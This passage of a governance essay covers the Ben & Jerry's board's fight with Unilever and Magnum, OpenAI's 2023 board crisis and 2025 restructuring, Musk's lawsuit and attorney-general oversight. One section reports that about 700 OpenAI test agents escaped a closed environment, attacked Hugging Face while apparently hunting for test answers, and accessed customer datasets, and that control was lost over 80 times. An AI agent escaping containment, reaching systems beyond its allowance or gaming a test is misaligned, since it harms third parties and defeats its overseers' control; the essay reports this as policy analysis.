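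The board sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise help the farmers who grew them. Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever refused to pay them, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of failing to make the promised payments and of blocking four attempts to speak about Israel on social media. It later also accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied the accusations.

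### How the owner emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, a plan it had announced before the second lawsuit. Magnum quickly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which Unilever had not done in 25 years. The limit counted time already served, so it disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also told directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 only Magnum's two appointees were left.

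Under the 2000 agreement, only the independent directors could remove one another. Magnum got around this by changing who was eligible to serve, and the directors have challenged that change in court. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that on 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the agreement did not entitle the directors to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He let their challenge to the new eligibility rules and the claims over missed payments go ahead.

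Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported that their experience includes civil rights, economic equity and free speech. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported Cohen's objection that the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments were meant to give the company the governance the merger agreement required.

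The company also plans to replace its charitable foundation. Unilever stopped funding the foundation in June 2025, saying that its trustees were resisting an audit. The foundation said it might not be able to continue, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

On 4 September 2026 Magnum filed its own claims against Mittal. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), it accused her of appointing friends to the board ahead of independent candidates and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyers called the claims an attempt to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights, and she is suing both companies for defamation. As of September, the court had not decided whether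 Magnum's bylaw changes were lawful. If Magnum's accusations are true, Mittal did much the same as the manager in Tirole's example, who gave his brother-in-law a contract and claimed it was good for the environment.

The dispute fits Fried and Reiter's theory fairly well, but they make the damage to Unilever look larger than the evidence supports. They note that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, and that Jope later said he would retire. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices in its headline. The report they cite on Jope's departure mentions a "GSK debacle", his failed bid for the drug company's consumer health business. The boycott clearly harmed Unilever, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other events.

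The directors' failure to stop the sales is much clearer, though it was not total. Zinger did not get the English trademarks, so the directors could say they had put some distance between their brand and the West Bank. The settlements also provided for at least $25 million for causes the directors favoured, if Unilever or Magnum pays it. Still, Unilever controlled the company's operations and had good reason to keep the Israeli business going, so the directors should have seen that it might bypass them.

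### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI's directors had far more power than those at Ben & Jerry's. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the subsidiary completely. Investors agreed to cap their returns, some at 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond the cap.

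Investors in OpenAI had no vote on who sat on its board. A notice warned them that they might lose their entire investment and would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation". The mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft nevertheless committed up to $13 billion and came to own 49 percent of the subsidiary.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

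On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Microsoft heard about the dismissal only a few minutes in advance.

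Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

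By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. On Wednesday 22 November the board announced that Altman would be chief executive again. D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

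The director's answer to Kwon was right in principle. A charity can have good reasons to close, and if OpenAI had been about to cause a catastrophe, humanity would have been better off without it. But a board could use the same reasoning to defend almost any decision. Staff and investors needed to know what Altman had done that was bad enough to justify risking the company's destruction, and the directors told them very little.

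### Why they dismissed him

In its public statement, the board complained about Altman's honesty and did not mention safety. Journalists reported that some directors also thought he was releasing products too quickly, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterwards. He had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. One former director later said that the board had aimed to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

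Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo before Altman's dismissal. In it, he accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. A board without a mission to benefit humanity might also dismiss a chief executive it believed had done this.

This makes it less likely that the directors were trying to stop a particular dangerous product, though they may still have been concerned about safety. Directors who meet only occasionally rely on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building and how well it has tested it, so if they think he is misleading them, they can't judge whether the company is being careful. However, the board's silence left employees to guess whether it had acted because of evidence, fear of AI or personal dislike.

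### Staff who own shares

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from an idea of Hart and Zingales. They worried about listed companies, where no small shareholder feels responsible for what happens. Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $1,000 more than her shares are worth and plans to make the company more profitable by polluting a river. She would give up $50,000 to save the river if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, saving the river is worth only 5 cents to her when she decides whether to sell. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins. Boards that expect this may start polluting first, to keep the share price high and deter bidders.

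OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that it had neglected to guard against "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who are indispensable to the company and also have a large stake in its profits. The chapter calls its account of the crisis partly speculative, but the theory is plausible.

Employees who receive only a salary usually prefer a cautious employer, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. Owning shares can reverse this preference. Suppose a risky product has a 60 percent chance of tripling the company's value and a 40 percent chance of bankrupting it. An engineer with $2 million in shares would have $6 million if the product succeeded, so the gamble raises the average value of her shares from $2 million to $3.6 million. If the company failed, she could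 easily find another job, because skilled AI researchers are scarce.

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake that November. They were expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the board dismissed Altman, investors began to pull out, and some considered valuing the company at zero. The sale went ahead once he returned, and closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A stake worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the later one, before allowing for any new shares.

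Microsoft had a different kind of power. OpenAI relied on its data centres, and Altman had said that losing access to them would effectively paralyse the company's work. Microsoft also offered to hire everyone who left OpenAI. Without that offer, the employees' threat to quit would have been much weaker, because 700 people would have had to find jobs at the same time.

Employees may have signed the letter for reasons other than greed. Some may have trusted Altman more than they trusted directors they hardly knew, and others may have thought that an unexplained dismissal was itself bad for the mission. They all signed the same letter, so it doesn't show how many would have signed without shares.

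OpenAI could hardly have paid everyone in cash. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But directors who had started to care more about profit could choose an easy test of safety, so the chapter favors having an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge it. Timing is also a problem, because such awards usually depend on about three years' results, while the worst consequences of today's research might not appear for decades.

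Another suggestion is to borrow money on unusual terms and use it to pay staff. A company could issue bonds that it has to repay only if it fails to meet its social goals, or debt that turns into shares if its founders abandon the mission. Either would give existing shareholders a financial reason to protect the mission. But few investors would buy a bond that isn't repaid if the company meets its goals, and AI developers need many billions of dollars.

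### Who held the board to account

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were legally accountable to almost no one. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over it but could hardly have investigated it properly in five days. In practice, the directors answered to employees and Microsoft, though neither had any legal right to decide who ran the company.

The crisis is strong evidence for Freeman's reply that managers with more stakeholders have more people to answer to. OpenAI's employees forced out most of the board in less than a week, whereas outside shareholders at Meta have tried for years to remove Zuckerberg and failed. The OpenAI directors' defeat also counts against the claim that a company with a broad mission answers to nobody.

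But the employees and Microsoft did not represent humanity, and most of them stood to gain from the company's growth. They could punish the directors, but they knew little about why the directors had acted and had no agreed standard for judging whether the decision was justified. A well-founded decision to slow the company down might have provoked the same letter. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous release would therefore need to persuade much of the staff beforehand, or at least publish its evidence quickly.

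### How much two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI as a second case of double trouble. The directors put investors' money at risk, Altman stayed, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left and started rival companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

That is possible, but Fried and Reiter offer no measure of OpenAI's safety before or after the crisis. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and it isn't obvious whether careful researchers do more good inside the leading company or at a rival. Investors who held on also did well, since three months later the company was worth far more than at the start of the year. Fried and Reiter allow for this by saying that overseers "endangered or harmed" investors, but that wording combines two quite different outcomes, nearly losing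 money and actually losing it.

Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the directors' motives are uncertain at both companies, but argue that the motives don't matter because the outcome was the same. This is reasonable as a warning to investors about risk, but it weakens their claim that the directors defeated their own mission. If OpenAI's directors mainly wanted to remove a dishonest chief executive, they failed at an ordinary management task, and directors elected by shareholders could have failed at it too. Fried and Reiter doubt that normal directors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right about the boycott, but less clearly so about Altman's firing.

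Two failures are also too few to show how often such boards fail. Ben & Jerry's had about 21 years without an open conflict before 2021, and OpenAI had about four before 2023, which makes two breakdowns in roughly 25 combined years. If breakdowns happen at random and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval is from about one per century to one every three or four years. An investor might accept the lower rate but would be alarmed by the higher one. The average rate may not mean much anyway, because the two companies were so different.

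Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, but doesn't say which one or who hired him. Readers can check most of the argument against public documents, so the disclosure is no reason to dismiss it, but judgments that depend on one side's account deserve closer scrutiny. For example, Fried and Reiter say that a position on Israel did not fit Ben & Jerry's historical mission. Their reading of the documents is sensible, but the directors disagreed, and the first lawsuit settled before a court could rule on the question.

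These cases are also evidence against the prediction that overseers will do too little, because both boards took drastic action against the wishes of people with much more money. But those people won in the end. Ben & Jerry's ice cream stayed on sale, Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had resisted lost their seats. Overseers may therefore do too much once and too little afterwards, because later directors have seen what happened. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will soon act as the board did in 2023, and think they may be tempted to put growth ahead of the mission.

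### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Other companies have had self-appointed controllers for decades without a crisis like OpenAI's. A charitable trust that supports a school for children in need holds about 80 percent of the votes at the American chocolate maker Hershey. The trustees choose their own successors and every Hershey director. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs. Public shareholders cannot remove these controllers, just as OpenAI's investors could not remove its board in 2023.

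The difference is what the controllers want. Hershey's trustees need dividends to pay for the school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four aims. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business, and the other three, which cover medical research, diabetes care and other good causes, depend on money from the company. If a new chocolate bar or drug makes a large profit, the shareholders and the good cause both gain.

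| Company | What its controllers want | Does it have outside investors? | Do mission and profit conflict sharply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hershey | Dividends for a school | Yes | Rarely |
| Novo Nordisk | A stable company, and money for research and good causes | Yes | Rarely |
| Patagonia | Protection of the environment | No | Sometimes |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | A social mission and the integrity of the brand | Yes, through Unilever | Yes |
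| OpenAI in 2023 | AI that is safe and benefits humanity | Yes | Yes |

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, can give up profit for its mission without conflict with investors, because a trust and a nonprofit own all of it and no outside investor loses money. The comparison suggests that self-appointed controllers cause serious trouble only when a company also has investors and a mission that is likely to cost them a lot. This is the most useful part of Fried and Reiter's paper, and it explains the trouble better than unaccountability alone, since Hershey's trustees are unaccountable just as OpenAI's former directors were.

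Even so, controllers who want dividends may disagree with shareholders. In July 2002 Hershey's trustees announced a plan to sell the company, and the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, feared the sale would harm the town of Hershey and went to court to stop it. The trustees abandoned the plan, and the price fell to $65. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, estimates that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The attorney general had used his power over charities to protect local jobs, although the trust's purpose was to support the school.

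An AI developer could copy Hershey by giving control to a charity that depends on the company's dividends, and the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake already gives it some of the same financial motive. Investors would have much less to fear from such a charity. But suppose the company could earn $10 billion by releasing a system that was likely to do $30 billion of damage to other people. A charity with a quarter of the shares would gain $2.5 billion, which could pay for a great many schools. Its trustees would have a strong reason to allow the release, although an AI developer has mission overseers mainly to prevent releases like this.

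## Who enforces the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit

Pennsylvania's attorney general could stop the sale of Hershey because a charity controlled the company. A charity also controls OpenAI, so two state attorneys general have some authority over it. They are Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments, but Bonta sued just over a year later.

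### Why a state official represents humanity

Because a charity has no owners, the OpenAI Foundation's directors could not keep the proceeds if it sold all its shares in OpenAI Group. If it closed, its assets would have to go to another charitable use. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, a grant-making charity, cites California cases that treat everything a charity of this kind owns as property in a charitable trust. This rule protects the money from the directors, but it also means that nobody else becomes poorer when they waste it, so nobody has the financial reason to sue that the Dodge brothers had.

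A charity's beneficiaries do have a reason to sue, but courts rarely let them unless they belong to a small, well-defined group, such as the residents of an almshouse. OpenAI's beneficiaries include more than eight billion people who want different things. If any of them could sue, a patient waiting for a new drug might sue to speed the company up while an illustrator sued to slow it down, and the charity would have to spend money answering both.

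English law dealt with this problem by having the Crown's attorney general act for the public, and American states adopted the same solution. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Delaware has about a million residents, so a fairly small electorate chooses the official who represents these beneficiaries. California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

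A few other people may be able to sue. California law lets a charity's directors sue over a breach of its trust, and the state's attorney general can authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. Delaware law seems more restrictive, since the state's supreme court held in 2008 that a director of an ordinary company could not sue on the company's behalf. A dissenting member of the Foundation's board might therefore have standing under California law but not Delaware law.

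Donors usually have no standing to sue over how a charity spends their gifts, because the money is no longer theirs. If they could sue whenever they disliked the spending, they would keep control of money they had given away and often deducted from their taxes. Donors can protect themselves by writing conditions into a gift agreement. In many states, someone who sets up a formal charitable trust can also sue to enforce it, and Elon Musk later argued that his dealings with OpenAI's founders had created such a trust.

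### The plan that OpenAI gave up

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff to support health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would have lost power too, because they supervise charities and can oversee OpenAI's business only through the nonprofit's control of it.

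Jennings had begun a review that October, when news of the plan came out, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Bonta's office investigated as well. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and the two offices spent the next few months negotiating what control would mean. Not For Private Gain counts twenty concessions that they obtained.

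| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What the attorneys general oversee | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and OpenAI's commitments |
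| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profit above investors' caps | Perhaps 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

Not For Private Gain, whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, called the result a substantial improvement on the plan but said the mission gained nothing from restructuring at all. Both judgments seem right. The attorneys general preserved much that OpenAI had proposed to give up, but the nonprofit still controls less than it did in 2023.

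### What OpenAI agreed to

The agreement with the California Attorney General adds only a little to the standard for judging OpenAI. Besides the clause about safety and security decisions, it requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter. The Charter promises that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Outsiders could test this promise more easily, but Not For Private Gain notes that it would legally bind the company only if it were in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

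The Foundation has the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, which entitles it to judge them, and it can penalize them by dismissing them. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but investors other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

The Foundation's 26 percent stake makes even that difficult. If the Foundation opposed a dismissal and every share carried one vote, investors would need about 90 percent of the other votes to reach two-thirds. Selling new shares to investors would weaken this protection. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15 percent, about 78 percent of the other votes would be enough.

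The Foundation can veto a change of OpenAI Group's mission, a sale of the company, and the creation of new shares that carry a vote for directors. These vetoes stop OpenAI Group from escaping the Foundation's control. They are a narrow sanction, since they don't cover ordinary decisions about prices, hiring or lobbying. They also last only as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up.

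The Foundation's strongest power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can make OpenAI reduce a system's dangers before releasing it, or stop the release, even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. It therefore has both the right to judge the decisions that matter most to the public and a sanction to enforce its judgment. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend the board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. Like the directors in 2023, he depends on managers to tell the board what is going on.

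Not For Private Gain doubted that a few part-time directors could check the work of thousands of employees, and asked for the committee to have full-time staff. The agreement makes this possible by requiring OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation would therefore be partly to blame if the committee had too few staff, though staff on loan from OpenAI Group might hesitate to criticise their employer. Outsiders also can't easily know what the committee may do, because much of its authority is defined in a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published a year later.

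Several terms are meant to make the directors more impartial. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent of management, although that board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both that board and the Foundation's must take yearly training from outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer on how the two jobs differ. The Foundation had a year to find one director besides Kolter who would serve only on its board.

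The agreement gives Bonta's office information that the public does not receive. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. The Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a loss of its power to appoint directors or a move out of California. The notice does not let him veto these changes, so if he objected, he would have three weeks to persuade the directors or ask a judge to stop them. The agreement names a San Francisco court to hear disputes but sets no penalty for a breach.

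The Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. Apart from its votes, the stake funds good causes but does not help hold OpenAI accountable, and it may make the Foundation a less impartial judge. The Foundation will receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake's value implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, so the price would reach that target at a valuation of about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares. If OpenAI were worth $4.8 trillion in the fourteenth year and the committee had to decide whether to delay a model it had doubts about, the Foundation could lose all of the extra shares by delaying. Not For Private Gain warned that this arrangement would reward speed when the public needed caution.

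### The first year

In October 2026 campaigners published *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on a year of its commitments. The website appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups. On the site, the campaigners describe a May 2026 letter to Bonta as theirs, and the Economic Security Project announced that the coalition had asked him to revisit the agreement while Musk's lawsuit was producing new evidence. The campaigners write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. They were therefore unlikely to give it a good grade, and the facts they report are more useful than the grades.

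OpenAI met the deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The two finance executives it added in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, but on 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to its own board alone. Not For Private Gain had asked for an independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano plainly has that expertise. The campaigners suspect that OpenAI wanted good publicity during an uproar over safety, and they may be right.

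The harder problem is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the other two, Christiano and Kolter, wanted to dismiss some of the Group's directors for neglecting safety, they would need six votes, so at least four of the nine would have to vote against themselves or their colleagues. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, but that attempt failed, which gives the present directors little encouragement to try again.

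The campaigners also complain that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement and disbanded four safety teams in about two years. The change of wording matters less than it might seem, because the agreement ties both organisations to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI can't amend by shortening the statement on a tax form. In October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence. The loss of the teams could matter more, because the Safety and Security Committee needs people inside the company to find the dangers it is supposed to judge. OpenAI disbanded one of the four teams, Preparedness, shortly before the company's most serious known accident.

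The most awkward findings concern directors' financial interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own shares. OpenAI has also been negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. The campaigners estimate that Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion.

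None of this proves that OpenAI paid too much. The company needs chips and electricity, and directors with a conflict can stay out of the decision while others compare prices. But if OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, a director who owned 1 percent of the supplier would gain about $10 million, while the Foundation's stake would lose about $260 million in value. Delaware's lenient rule for directors who own a PBC's stock would not help that director, because it doesn't cover shares in other companies.

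In May 2025, before the restructuring, OpenAI rejected a broader set of accusations. A petition from the San Francisco Foundation had accused it of misusing charitable assets. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that many of the legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts" and that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law. The response came too early to address complaints about the Cerebras contract or the new board. Bonta can ask about both at his quarterly meetings, but the campaigners can only take their complaints to him.

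### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce the mission himself. He had given OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unfairly, and Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to charity, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

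Altman and Brockman instead said at the trial that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI.

The court never had to choose between these accounts. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. He sued in August 2024, so his claim was in time only if the breach happened, or he learned of it, after August 2021. OpenAI argued that the three years began much earlier, since Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, he said, OpenAI gave up its limits on investors' profits.

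On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer, Molo, said he planned to appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

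William Savitt, who had defended stakeholder governance against Bebchuk and Tallarita, led OpenAI's defence. After the verdict, he told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one" and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be just stories. His account goes well beyond the verdict, since the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form. No court has decided whether Musk's money created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI's founders betrayed it by building an enormous business.

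An attorney general could still raise those questions. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, while Musk had three, so a suit over the events of 2019 remains possible until 2029. Bonta reserved all his rights when he signed the agreement, but he had just accepted a restructuring built on those events, and OpenAI would certainly point that out in court.

Musk's case does more to explain the rule against donors' lawsuits than to discredit it, because the donor who could afford three weeks of trial was also a competitor who stood to gain if OpenAI lost its structure. But the lawsuit also made public information that nobody else had obtained. Much of what the campaigners know about directors' stakes comes from documents that OpenAI had to give Musk's lawyers.

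### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly closed environment when agents running on those models escaped. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.) About 700 of them spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

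The attack revealed a gap in the Foundation's powers. A veto over releases cannot stop a model from doing damage before anyone proposes to release it. The Safety and Security Committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have demanded stricter testing beforehand. But it could hardly respond to an escape that the company had not noticed.

Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting with them, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents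 more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has also said that the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

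Neither of Bonta's legal claims depends on OpenAI's mission. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading customers, breaking its own internal policies and putting growth ahead of safety, but does not mention its promise to benefit humanity or the 2025 agreement.

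Bonta could therefore have brought much the same case against a company with no mission. Four nonprofits filed such a case that month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites intrusions by AI agents into an Australian health database and other systems. Tyler Whitmer, one of the nonprofits' lawyers, also signed Not For Private Gain's statement on the restructuring. A suit by the Florida Attorney General's Office likewise names the Foundation as a defendant but relies on consumer protection law and common law.

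Bonta had good reasons to choose these laws. To win under charity law, he would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties, which is harder than showing that OpenAI had misdescribed its safeguards. The Unfair Competition Law also carries a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The maximum total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, about one two-millionth of OpenAI's 2026 valuation. If it counted a million misled customers instead, the maximum would be $5 billion.

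Part of any penalty would come from the Foundation, whose money is supposed to benefit humanity. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would do the public more good than a penalty. Bonta has asked for such an order, and for any profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

The dispute over information is the part of the lawsuit most closely related to the 2025 agreement. OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public documents and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, regular meetings did not give him the information he needed, and even subpoenas did not get it quickly.

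### How much depends on the attorneys general

Two officials outside OpenAI can hold it to its mission: Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware. They represent the public by law, receive information that shareholders and campaigners don't, and can go to court without owning 2 percent of the company. Their intervention in 2025 led OpenAI to give up a plan that would have removed its nonprofit from control. This seriously weakens the claim that a company with a mission to benefit humanity is necessarily accountable to no one.

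But the attorneys general were in an unusually strong position that year. OpenAI wanted to restructure before selling shares to the public, and a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for years, so OpenAI had more to lose from delay than they did. Now that the restructuring is complete, OpenAI needs their cooperation much less often. If it neglects its mission without changing its structure, they have to notice, gather the evidence and prove a case.

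Enforcing the mission takes money, and OpenAI can spend far more on lawyers than a state charity regulator can. The agreement requires the Foundation to pay for Bonta's outside experts only when they review one of the few transactions that require 21 days' notice. The state has to pay for ordinary supervision, including finding out whether 700 agents escaped because of bad luck or bad management.

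Enforcement also takes the will to act, and elected officials have local interests. The agreement notes, before it mentions the mission, that OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and the first commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta listed "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" among his achievements, alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. A Californian attorney general might one day have to choose between a safer OpenAI and one that stays in San Francisco, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general chose the town of Hershey over the school.

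Bonta's lawsuit is good evidence that he, at least, will take on the company despite those jobs. A successor might not, and could even end the memorandum if OpenAI agreed, since only the two parties need to consent. Jennings is a partial safeguard, because she obtained similar commitments and can act alone. If both offices lost interest, the campaigners could still write to them, but could take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting the mission only if an attorney general authorised them to sue in the state's name.

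## Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders

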